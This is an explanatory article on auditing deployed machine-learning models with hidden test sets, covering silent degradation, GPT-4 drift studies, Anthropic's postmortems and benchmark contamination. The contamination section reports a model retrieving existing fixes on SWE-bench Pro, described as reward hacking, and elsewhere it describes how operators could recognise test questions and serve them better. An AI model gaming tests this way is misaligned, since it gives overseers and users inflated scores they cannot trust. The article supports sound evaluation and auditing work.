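# Hidden test sets and third-party rating services for monitoring the accuracy of deployed machine-learning models

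## What it means for users to check a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a program that a developer fits to examples instead of writing out as rules. A model fitted to enough medical scans with known diagnoses can label a new scan, and one fitted to enough text can answer questions in prose. Most people who depend on these models have no copy of them. They send each input over a network to a company, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back an output. The company alone controls which model it runs and in what state. Outsiders can check the service with a hidden test set, which is a set of questions with known answers. The company has not seen these questions and cannot tell them apart from ordinary use. Users, or someone acting for them, repeatedly send the questions to the service and track the score.

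### Parties and terms

The *operator* is the company that runs a deployed model and can change it (much of the literature says "provider"). A *user* is a person or organisation that sends inputs to the model and relies on its outputs. An *auditor* is an outside party that tests the model on behalf of users, a regulator or the public. A *rating service* is an organisation that repeatedly tests many operators' models and publishes the scores. A user willing to spend the time can also do its own auditing. There may be more than one company between the user and the model. *KBF* (2026), a proposal for auditing language models, deals with relays, which are firms that sell access to an advertised model but choose for themselves where to send each request. A relay also counts as an operator because it can change what the user gets.

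For example, a clinic might send its scans to a remote classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here "disease" and "no disease". The clinic has 400 old scans that it has kept private, with diagnoses confirmed by later examinations. To test the model, it sends these scans through the service without the diagnoses, mixed in with the day's work, and then compares the model's answers with the confirmed diagnoses.

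*Accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the output is right. If the classifier labels 368 of the 400 scans correctly, its accuracy on those scans is 92%. The clinic cares about accuracy on the patients it sees, which it can only estimate from a sample. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms. If 40 of the 400 scans show disease, a program that returned "no disease" every time would still score 90%, so a careful clinic would also count separately the diseased scans and the healthy scans that the classifier labels correctly. The case for a hidden test is the same whichever of these figures the clinic uses.

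The examples to which a developer fits a model are its *training data*. A model can reproduce the answers in its training data and still fail on new inputs, so its score on those examples is a poor measure of its accuracy. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training starts, as *held-out data*. A *test set* is a held-out collection on which someone scores the finished model. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, separate training data from validation data, which developers use to tune a model's settings, and from testing data, which is used for an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. However, a developer knows what is in its own test set, and may have run the test a year before a patient's scan arrives. The clinic's 400 scans are hidden from the operator as well as held out from training, and the clinic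 can test the model on them next month.

The clinic reaches the classifier through an *interface*, a fixed channel that accepts inputs and returns outputs. The version meant for software is called an API, or application programming interface. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) points out that several models may sit behind one interface, as when a speech-to-speech translation service chains together speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. The customer doesn't see these separate models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that users and outside auditors of hosted language models typically see a fixed, user-facing interface, and that they have no access to the operator's internal logs. They can learn about the model only by sending inputs and looking at outputs.

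### What operators promise

An operator can change its model without its users knowing, and it may have a reason not to tell them. Large models are expensive to run, and Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019), working at IBM, argued in *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* that a supplier may be tempted to charge for a good model and run a cheap one. They imagined a supplier that advertises a neural network with hundreds of layers but runs a support vector machine, an older and lighter kind of classifier, trained on far fewer images. Operators can also make their services worse by accident, and some have.

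A customer's contract may not cover a model's accuracy. Cloud companies sign service level agreements, which *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) describes as sets of objectives, each with a threshold for a measurable quantity, such as a response time under 50 milliseconds. Canim and colleagues noticed that Google's agreement for its machine-learning service covered uptime and similar quantities but not accuracy.

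The published service agreements of the large sellers do not cover accuracy. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026, promises 99.5% uptime for most models and, for customers who reserve capacity, a minimum output speed on some of them. It counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error code for at least five consecutive minutes. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* describes a premium plan for large customers with 99.9% uptime and a speed guarantee. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers only uptime, and defines an error as any request that returns a 500 code, the standard signal that a server has failed. Under Google's and Amazon's definitions, a wrong answer that is delivered normally does not count as a failure.

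Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* is the closest thing to the clinic's own contract. It covers image classifiers and sets their uptime target at 99.9%. A classifier that labelled every scan "no disease", promptly and without error codes, would meet that target. Some outright failures also produce no error code. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that host openly available language models, found services that returned a success code with an error message inside the reply.

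In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. None of the six companies promised accuracy or stability, and paying customers accepted the same terms as everyone else. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice, though they allowed 30 days' notice of changes to the terms themselves. Pandit and colleagues conclude that consumers who suspect a service has become worse have to work out for themselves what quality means and then assess it. Anthropic's contract for schools similarly makes the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit the customer's purpose.

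Besides caution, operators have a practical reason for this pattern. A company can count error codes and seconds from its own logs without knowing the right answers. To promise 92% accuracy, it would have to agree with the customer on which cases to count and who marks them. Jouneaux and Cabot add that researchers have not settled on a definition of quality for AI software. The contract language they propose allows a drift measure, which subtracts the average of some quantity over an earlier period from its average over the latest one. The clinic could use such a measure if it had correct answers to average over.

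Accuracy guarantees exist where the parties do have correct answers. Munich Re's *aiSure* insurance, offered since 2018, backs the warranties some AI vendors give on their models' performance. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, from March 2026, the insurer Mosaic now offers up to €15 million of such cover together with Munich Re. The vendor and its customer agree on a threshold, for example that a fraud detector will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, and the policy pays if the model doesn't meet it. Before taking on the risk, the insurer needs past data that compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The parties negotiate each agreement individually, so a small clinic that buys a standard service is unlikely to get one.

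Under *Article 15*, as presented on the European Commission's page, makers of systems that European law classes as high-risk will have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and design the systems to perform consistently throughout their life. The EU has postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Diagnostic software would probably belong to the second group. Even after the requirements take effect, the clinic will still need a way to check whether the service achieves its declared accuracy.

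The idea that outsiders should be able to check a deployed model is older than today's language models. In 2018 Arnold and colleagues, also at IBM, proposed that suppliers of AI services publish a standard declaration about each one, like those that manufacturers issue for other products. One item on their questionnaire asks the supplier to describe "how a third party could independently verify the performance of the service". They filled in a specimen for an invented fingerprint-matching company, which answered that anyone could call the service through the same interface as its customers. The company answered "No" when asked whether any third party had done so, and "Proprietary" when asked how it monitored the service for drift. Arnold and colleagues did not want suppliers to pick their own measures and test conditions, but they hoped that precise standards would make compulsory outside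 testing unnecessary. That depends on suppliers repeating the tests and issuing a new declaration after every change, and users cannot see whether they do.

Canim and colleagues described a test that the customer runs. The customer collects inputs for which it knows the true labels and sends each one both to a trusted supplier and to the intermediary that claims to resell that supplier's model. It then compares the two accuracies, and using more inputs makes the comparison more reliable. The clinic has no trusted copy, so it has to compare the service's accuracy with that of the same service at an earlier date.

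### The argument for a hidden test

Say the classifier scored 92% on the 400 scans in January, which the clinic takes as its *baseline*, the early score against which it compares later ones. In June the score is 85%. The clinic would like to conclude that the service has become less accurate for its patients. To get there it needs five premises:

1. The questions resemble the cases for which the user relies on the service, and the answers on file are correct.
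2. The operator has neither trained the model on the questions nor given them special treatment.
3. The difference between the scores is larger than chance would explain.
4. The service that the tester reaches is the service that users receive.
5. Whoever reports the scores reports them truthfully.

If all five premises hold, the score tracks the accuracy that users get, though it may not equal it. For example, if the 400 scans are a little harder than the clinic's usual ones, the scores of 92% in January and 85% in June both understate the service's accuracy, but the drop between them can still be real. To decide whether the service is accurate enough to keep using, the clinic needs to know the level of accuracy as well as the change, so the resemblance in premise 1 must be close.

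Premise 1 excludes test sets drawn from the wrong patients. If the old scans all come from adults and the clinic now sees mostly children, a steady score on those scans is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the clinic's current patients. The test set also has to keep resembling the patients over time. Arnold and colleagues describe dataset shift, a change over time in the relationship between inputs and right answers, as a well-known cause of falling performance. It can lower the accuracy that patients get even when the operator changes nothing, and a test set from before the shift would not reveal the drop. The other half of the premise excludes a faulty answer key. If 20 of the 400 diagnoses in the key were wrong, a perfect classifier would score 95%, and an operator that corrected its model's mistakes on just those 20 scans would see the score fall.

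The danger behind premise 2 is that a score can stay high while the service declines. This can happen through *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data, because the model may then reproduce the answers without being any better at reading scans. It can also happen if the operator recognises the test and gives it better service than ordinary users get, for example by sending the clinic's 400 scans to its best model and the day's other scans to a cheaper one.

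Chance can affect the score in two ways. The 400 scans come from only a sample of the patients the clinic might see, and another 400 would have given a somewhat different score. Some services, especially language models, can also answer the same question differently on different days. Under Premise 3, a drop from 368 correct answers to 365 is not enough for the clinic to conclude that the service has declined. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same scan, even that small drop proves that something changed, but it is weak evidence that the service has become worse for patients outside the sample.

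Premise 4 can fail even when nobody has done anything wrong. A technician might run the 400 scans through the operator's demonstration website while the clinic's daily scans go through hospital software that calls an older version of the model. Language models have more ways for a mismatch to arise, because operators add a *product layer* of instructions, default settings, memory handling and tools before releasing the model to the public. For instance, OpenAI's premium plan gives a customer access to one specific snapshot of a model. A good score for that snapshot would not establish how accurate the ChatGPT app is.

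A clinic that tests a model for its own benefit can satisfy Premise 5 with little more than careful bookkeeping. The premise is much more demanding for a rating service, which must not adjust a score to please an operator who pays it or leave out, without saying so, the months when its own equipment failed. Readers of a rating cannot check for either problem by re-marking the test, because the service has to keep the questions from the operator, and publishing them would reveal them to the operator too.

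## How deployed models change without notice

Suppose the clinic's doctors think in June that the classifier makes more mistakes than it did in January. The operator may have let the service get worse. *Degradation* is a lasting fall in the accuracy users receive while the model's name stays the same. It is one form of *silent change*, which is any unannounced change to the service, including improvements. But the doctors could also get this impression even if nobody had changed the service.

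The clinic's patients may have changed, or it may have bought a new scanner, so the classifier now receives inputs unlike its training data. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this "distribution shift" from a change in the service itself, where the same inputs produce different outputs. Methods for detecting distribution shift usually check statistics of the incoming data, which would look normal even if the operator had swapped the model. By resubmitting the same old scans, the clinic can rule out a shift in the inputs.

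The right answers can change too, as when a medical body lowers the threshold for diagnosing a disease. The old answer key is then out of date. If the operator updates the classifier to the new definition, its score on that key will fall even though patients are getting better answers. The clinic therefore has to recheck its key whenever the definition changes.

Users' expectations also rise. During a wave of complaints about OpenAI's GPT-4, the programmer Simon Willison doubted that the model was getting weaker and thought it more likely that people were noticing more of its flaws once the novelty had worn off (Willison, 2023, *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*). Earlier test scores help guard against this because they give a basis for comparison that doesn't depend on users' memories.

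### Causes on the operator's side

The simplest cause is that the operator replaces the model with a newer version under the same name. Operators often sell models under general names that let them do this whenever they like. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues put ChatGPT-5 through long conversations twice, two months apart, under one such name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed between the two tests.

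An operator can also keep the same model but reduce the precision of its arithmetic. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of stored numbers. Storing each number with fewer binary digits saves memory and computing time but introduces small rounding errors. These seldom matter, except when two possible outputs are almost tied and the errors lead the model to choose the worse one.

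The serving software assigns each request to a machine and turns the model's calculations into a reply. A fault in this software can also make the answers worse, even when the model hasn't changed.

Operators of language models may also make them refuse more questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 1,506 questions from opinion polls to GPT-4. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% of them. The June version answered 22.1%, typically refusing the rest on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions. On 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, the share answered fell from 21% to 5%. Answering fewer sensitive questions is probably an improvement, but whether it is better to answer fewer opinion questions depends on the user. Someone who used GPT-4 to simulate survey responses would have lost most of the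 service.

Finally, the operator can change the product layer, which affects people who use the app but perhaps not customers who call the same model through the API.

### Prediction services and GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured silent changes in simpler services before they studied chatbots. In a 2021 study with Cai, they took twelve standard datasets for recognising spoken words, the sentiment of a text or the emotion on a face. They sent each dataset to three commercial services in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairings of dataset and service, and since the inputs were the same, the services must have changed. Some changes were improvements, but IBM's speech recogniser lost seven percentage points on recordings of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five". The dataset held 30,000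 recordings, too many for chance to explain a drop that large.

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended the record to 63 pairings of service and dataset and found shifts in more than 60% of them. IBM's recogniser scored 98.3% in 2020, 91.2% in 2021 and 98.5% in 2022, so a customer who tested only in 2020 and 2022 would have missed the drop. Baidu's sentiment analyser, by contrast, returned exactly the same predictions in all three years.

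Overall accuracy can also hide large changes in a model's predictions. Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of IBM's speech recogniser on another set of spoken digits rose from 74.7% to 78.0%, but a fifth of its predictions changed because the update corrected some errors and introduced others. Microsoft's recogniser became slightly less accurate on that set, yet its confidence scores rose by about 32%. If a clinic sent only low-confidence scans to a doctor, a similar update to its classifier would lead it to send fewer scans even though the classifier had become less accurate.

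The best-known study of how deployed models change tested GPT-4, and its headline result was misleading. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two *snapshots* of the model, frozen versions from March and June 2023 that OpenAI offered. In the first version of their paper, they asked both snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% for the March snapshot to 2.4% for the June one, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts.

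In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They then tried the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in the default answer looked like a collapse in accuracy.

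Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from behaviour. A language model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which the operator doesn't repeat. Cheaper rounds of later training, called fine-tuning, change how the model responds to a given request, and can bring out or suppress a capability. They argued that all the paper's findings were consistent with a change in behaviour, and that none showed a loss of capability.

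In a revised version, Chen and colleagues balanced the test with 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor found all the models equally bad, but they used different composites, leaving out numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, at least half of which are even. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall score of 84.0% means it labelled about 70% of the composites correctly, presumably the ones with obvious factors. The June version called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on any balanced test.

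The prompt explains much of the fall. Chen and colleagues told the models to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working and averaged 638 characters per answer, while the June version averaged four, enough for little more than "No". Without that instruction, the scores were 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the June version skip its working. The study therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had lost an ability, but anyone who relied on that prompt did get worse answers, which is degradation by the definition used here. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the effect on users can be very similar to that of a lost ability, since a method that worked in March may stop working in June.

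The results of the same study's programming test depended heavily on how the answers were scored. The researchers gave GPT-4 fifty recent problems and asked for code only. In March, 52% of its answers ran and passed the checks as delivered, but in June only 10% did. The June version had put quotation marks around its code to format it for display, which stopped the programs from running. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers were correct. The change would have broken software that ran the replies automatically, even though programmers who copied the code by hand would have got correct answers more often.

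The older GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on the prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, although 12.2% of its answers changed. Some differences between runs come from randomness in how a language model picks words. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion questions twice on each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June one. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, well above what that randomness would explain.

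### Three serving faults at Anthropic, 2025

Outside tests can show that a service changed, but rarely why. The most detailed explanations come from Anthropic, which has published two accounts of problems with its Claude models. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), describes three faults in Anthropic's serving software.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could accept much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the server that had handled the first one, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About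 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to *tokens* (the words and word fragments a model builds text from) that did not belong in the reply. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

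The third fault arose from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the program that prepares these calculations for Google's chips had converted some of them to 32 bits. Different parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. The fault was unintentional, and the company stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

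Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until near the end of the month. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

The clinic's kind of test would probably have struggled to detect the misrouting early in August, when it affected 0.8% of requests. A fault that affects only some requests lowers the expected score by the share of requests affected, multiplied by the loss of accuracy on those requests. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a model with a normal accuracy of 92% would have lost only 0.7 points, or about three questions out of 400. In the worst hour, a loss of 20 points on the affected requests would have lowered the overall score by 3.2 points. The effect also depended on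 the platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The corrupted characters did not appear on either platform, so an auditor testing Claude through either would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), concerns the product layer. Claude Code surrounds the model with instructions and tools so that it can read and edit a user's programs. Over six weeks, Anthropic made three changes that lowered Claude Code's quality, none of which affected the API.

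On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster. The company announced this change in a message inside the product and let users switch back, but most stayed on the new default. Users then complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

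The change of 26 March was meant to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Its engineers had trouble reproducing the problem because an internal experiment interfered and because an unrelated change in how the software displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions.

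Some customers normally work in sessions left idle this long, although Anthropic called such sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven of them open on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

On 16 April, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, it also added an instruction that limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Because the 3% figure comes from a single unnamed evaluation, it is a poor guide to how much the limit affected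 users' own work.

Each change reached a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic admitted that neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were running builds that differed from the public one.

An outside tester who sent questions straight to the API that spring would have missed all three changes. The model was the same, and a tester who set the reasoning effort explicitly would not have noticed the change in the product's default. To catch all three, the tester would have had to run the public version of Claude Code on its default settings, leave some sessions idle for over an hour before resuming them, and use enough programming tasks to detect a fall of 3%. Running the same tasks through the API would also have shown the source of the problem, because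 a falling score in the product and a steady one at the API indicates a problem in the layer between them.

Even then, some changes are hard to see. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays user reports that Claude Code passed parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Anthropic does not discuss this in its account. One commenter pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices and corrects poor work, but in an automated process the error may surface several steps later.

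### Complaints as evidence

Complaints continued with the models of late 2026. In August and September, some ChatGPT users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the setting for high reasoning effort, or that its reasoning sometimes broke down. These reports concern an existing service, but either a real fault or a run of bad luck could have produced them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, most of the feedback was negative because the model is bad at working out what the user wants, even though it solves extremely hard problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". These complaints were about a new model under a new name, so they are not evidence that an existing service got worse.

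Only some of the earlier complaints about degraded models have proved well founded. In 2023 many users believed that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 to save money, but Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence for this in the study that seemed to confirm it. In August 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that a botched software update had degraded its model Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the case was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The complaints of spring 2026 were also well founded.

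Complaints may surge after a model gets worse, but also after a viral post or an influx of new customers, and nobody counts the users who noticed nothing. The more likely a surge is without a fault, the weaker it is as evidence of one. Anthropic wrote in both of its accounts that it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

In spring 2026 Stella Laurenzo supported her complaint about Claude Code by publishing an analysis of 6,852 session files, which showed Claude doing less research before it edited code and reasoning less deeply. Anthropic was then still disputing claims of decline, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. Anthropic later confirmed three causes that, in InfoQ's judgement, fit the symptoms Laurenzo described, though it did not verify all of her claims. An operator's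 denial is therefore weak evidence too. But session files can't show how far accuracy fell, because they record how a model worked on tasks that vary from week to week and have no answer key.

In 2026, Anthropic credited its users with making the fixes possible, especially those who had sent reports through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Anyone can re-run such an example, and if the right answer is known, it works as a one-question test, although the operator can also read it once it is online.

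## Why the questions are hidden from the operator

A user who posts a failing example online helps the operator fix the fault, but also lets the operator prepare for that question. A right answer to it is then weak evidence of how well the service handles other questions. Publishing a whole test creates the same problem on a larger scale. The operator can train the model on the questions or tune it towards similar ones, and either can raise the score without an equal gain for users.

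### Training on the test and tuning towards it

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which includes published tests and their answers. The same could happen with the clinic's 400 scans if a doctor once contributed them, with their diagnoses, to a public research collection.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains direct evidence of contamination. The researchers gave four openly available language models a few solved examples and a question from a public test, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions, and copied a typing error, "examble". A comparable DeepSeek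 model reproduced 9.1%.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. The recalculated average may be too low, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them, or too high, since a model can have seen a question without reproducing it.

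Tuning is harder to spot. A developer that never trains on the test questions can still write similar ones for practice, fit the model's answers to the test's format, or guess what earns marks. The resulting scores often don't carry over to slightly different tasks. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks, but only 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

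Tuning doesn't always make the score misleading. If the operator trains its classifier on more scans like the clinic's, the clinic's patients benefit and the score should rise. The score becomes misleading when tuning improves the classifier's test results more than its accuracy in reading the clinic's scans. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares this to a student who has crammed for an exam and outscores a better student who has not.

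Models that can search the web can also look up the answers to a public test while taking it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, on the blog of the programming-tool company Cursor, reports an audit of the public test SWE-bench Pro, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved.

### Public tests and freshly written twins

One way to measure how much a model's score on a public test overstates its accuracy is to write a second test that is as similar as possible and keep it private. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original. When they mixed one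 new problem with four old ones, readers picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old, so the new test was probably no harder.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the twin test. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on it, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. Their developers may have kept the original test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

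An experiment on newer models supports that explanation. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem from several mathematics tests into a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with valid values, and a program that computes the answer. Each template yields new problems that need the same calculation. The researchers gave the original problems and the variants to 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the scores. AIME is an American school mathematics contest, and Beyond-AIME is a much less widely circulated set of problems that are at least as hard.

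| Test | Original problems | Fresh variants | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |

All 16 models did worse on the AIME variants. If the new numbers had just made the problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME, which was altered in the same way, should have fallen similarly, but they didn't. GSM8K has circulated the most widely, but its problems are now so easy that familiarity makes no difference. Familiarity seems to inflate scores mainly on problems that a model can't reliably solve unaided. It can also distort comparisons between models. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth place on the AIME 2024 originals but came twelfth on the variants. However, each AIME contest contributed only 30 problems, and the experiment can't show whether developers trained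 on the problems themselves or on close imitations.

A twin that only rewords the public questions can miss most of the contamination. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the public wording of a hundred test questions. Compared with unleaked questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases, because the paraphrases kept the same numbers and answers. An auditor comparing the originals with the paraphrases would have found a gap of only about six points. The clinic would face the same problem if it cropped or brightened scans that the operator already had, because a classifier that had memorised the diagnoses might still recognise the scans.

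Developers also choose which public tests to report, and this can look like contamination. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which includes tests that are not public. The model scored 74% on the public programming test SWE-bench Verified, against 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 44% on CAISI's private PortBench, against 60%. But it also trailed by 14 points on a security test that CAISI built from public challenges, so DeepSeek may just have reported the tests on which its model was strongest.

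### Falling scores and steady scores

For a user who monitors a service over time, the main danger of a known test is that it can hide a decline. Suppose the clinic's scans become public in February and the operator trains a new version of the classifier on them. The new version's accuracy on unfamiliar scans is 85%, down from 92%, but it has memorised the diagnoses for 40% of the 400 test scans. If *k* is the share of scans the classifier has memorised and *a* is its accuracy on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*, which here is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85, or 91%. The clinic would see a fall of one point, or four scans, and would reasonably attribute it to chance.

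If the classifier had already memorised those scans in January, both scores would be too high and the fall would shrink from 7 points to 4.2. In either case, contamination hides some of the decline. It can't easily make an unchanged service look worse, because knowing the questions normally raises a score. A fall on a known test is therefore evidence that the service has become worse, once the clinic has ruled out chance. A steady score is only weak evidence that the service has not become worse, because a worse service that had learned the questions could also get one.

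A score on a public test can fall even though users lose nothing. A developer might, for example, remove the test from the training data of its next model or stop tuning towards it. A change in the format of the answers can also lower a score, as happened with GPT-4's code. Even when a fall on a known test reflects a real loss of accuracy, it is a poor measure of how much accuracy users have lost.

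Trackers that reuse public exam questions can still detect changes in a model, which seems to show that secrecy is unnecessary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a trial of one that repeatedly sends a model algebra questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam. The tracker scored 0.878 at distinguishing altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

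Such a tracker can also detect when an operator reduces computation to save money, provided the reduction affects everyone. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, ran Gemma 4 31B on a fixed set of questions with and without its usual reasoning step. Without that step, its score fell by about one unit on an ability scale where the whole leaderboard spans roughly three. None of the models had seen those questions, so the effect might be smaller on a test that a model had partly memorised.

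*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026), which sends about a hundred fixed questions to each leading model every day, may have caught a real change in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to get worse during a nine-day trial, and the day after the trial ended, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. However, the tracker's scores in August varied enough from day to day to reorder the models, so the July dip is only suggestive.

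These trackers work as long as the operator treats their questions like any others. An operator that wanted to protect its MMLU score could compare each incoming request with a list of the questions and send only the matches to its best model. Public questions can still catch cost-cutting that the operator applies to everyone, and accidents such as Anthropic's serving faults if they are large enough. But an operator with a reason to protect its score could evade them, and a published rating that customers read would be such a reason.

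### Hiding the questions but not the design

If an auditor keeps everything about a test secret, readers can't judge what a score means. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, argues that the test's keeper should hide its *content* and publish its *design*. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method for combining the marks into a score. The design is the statement of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores do measure it.

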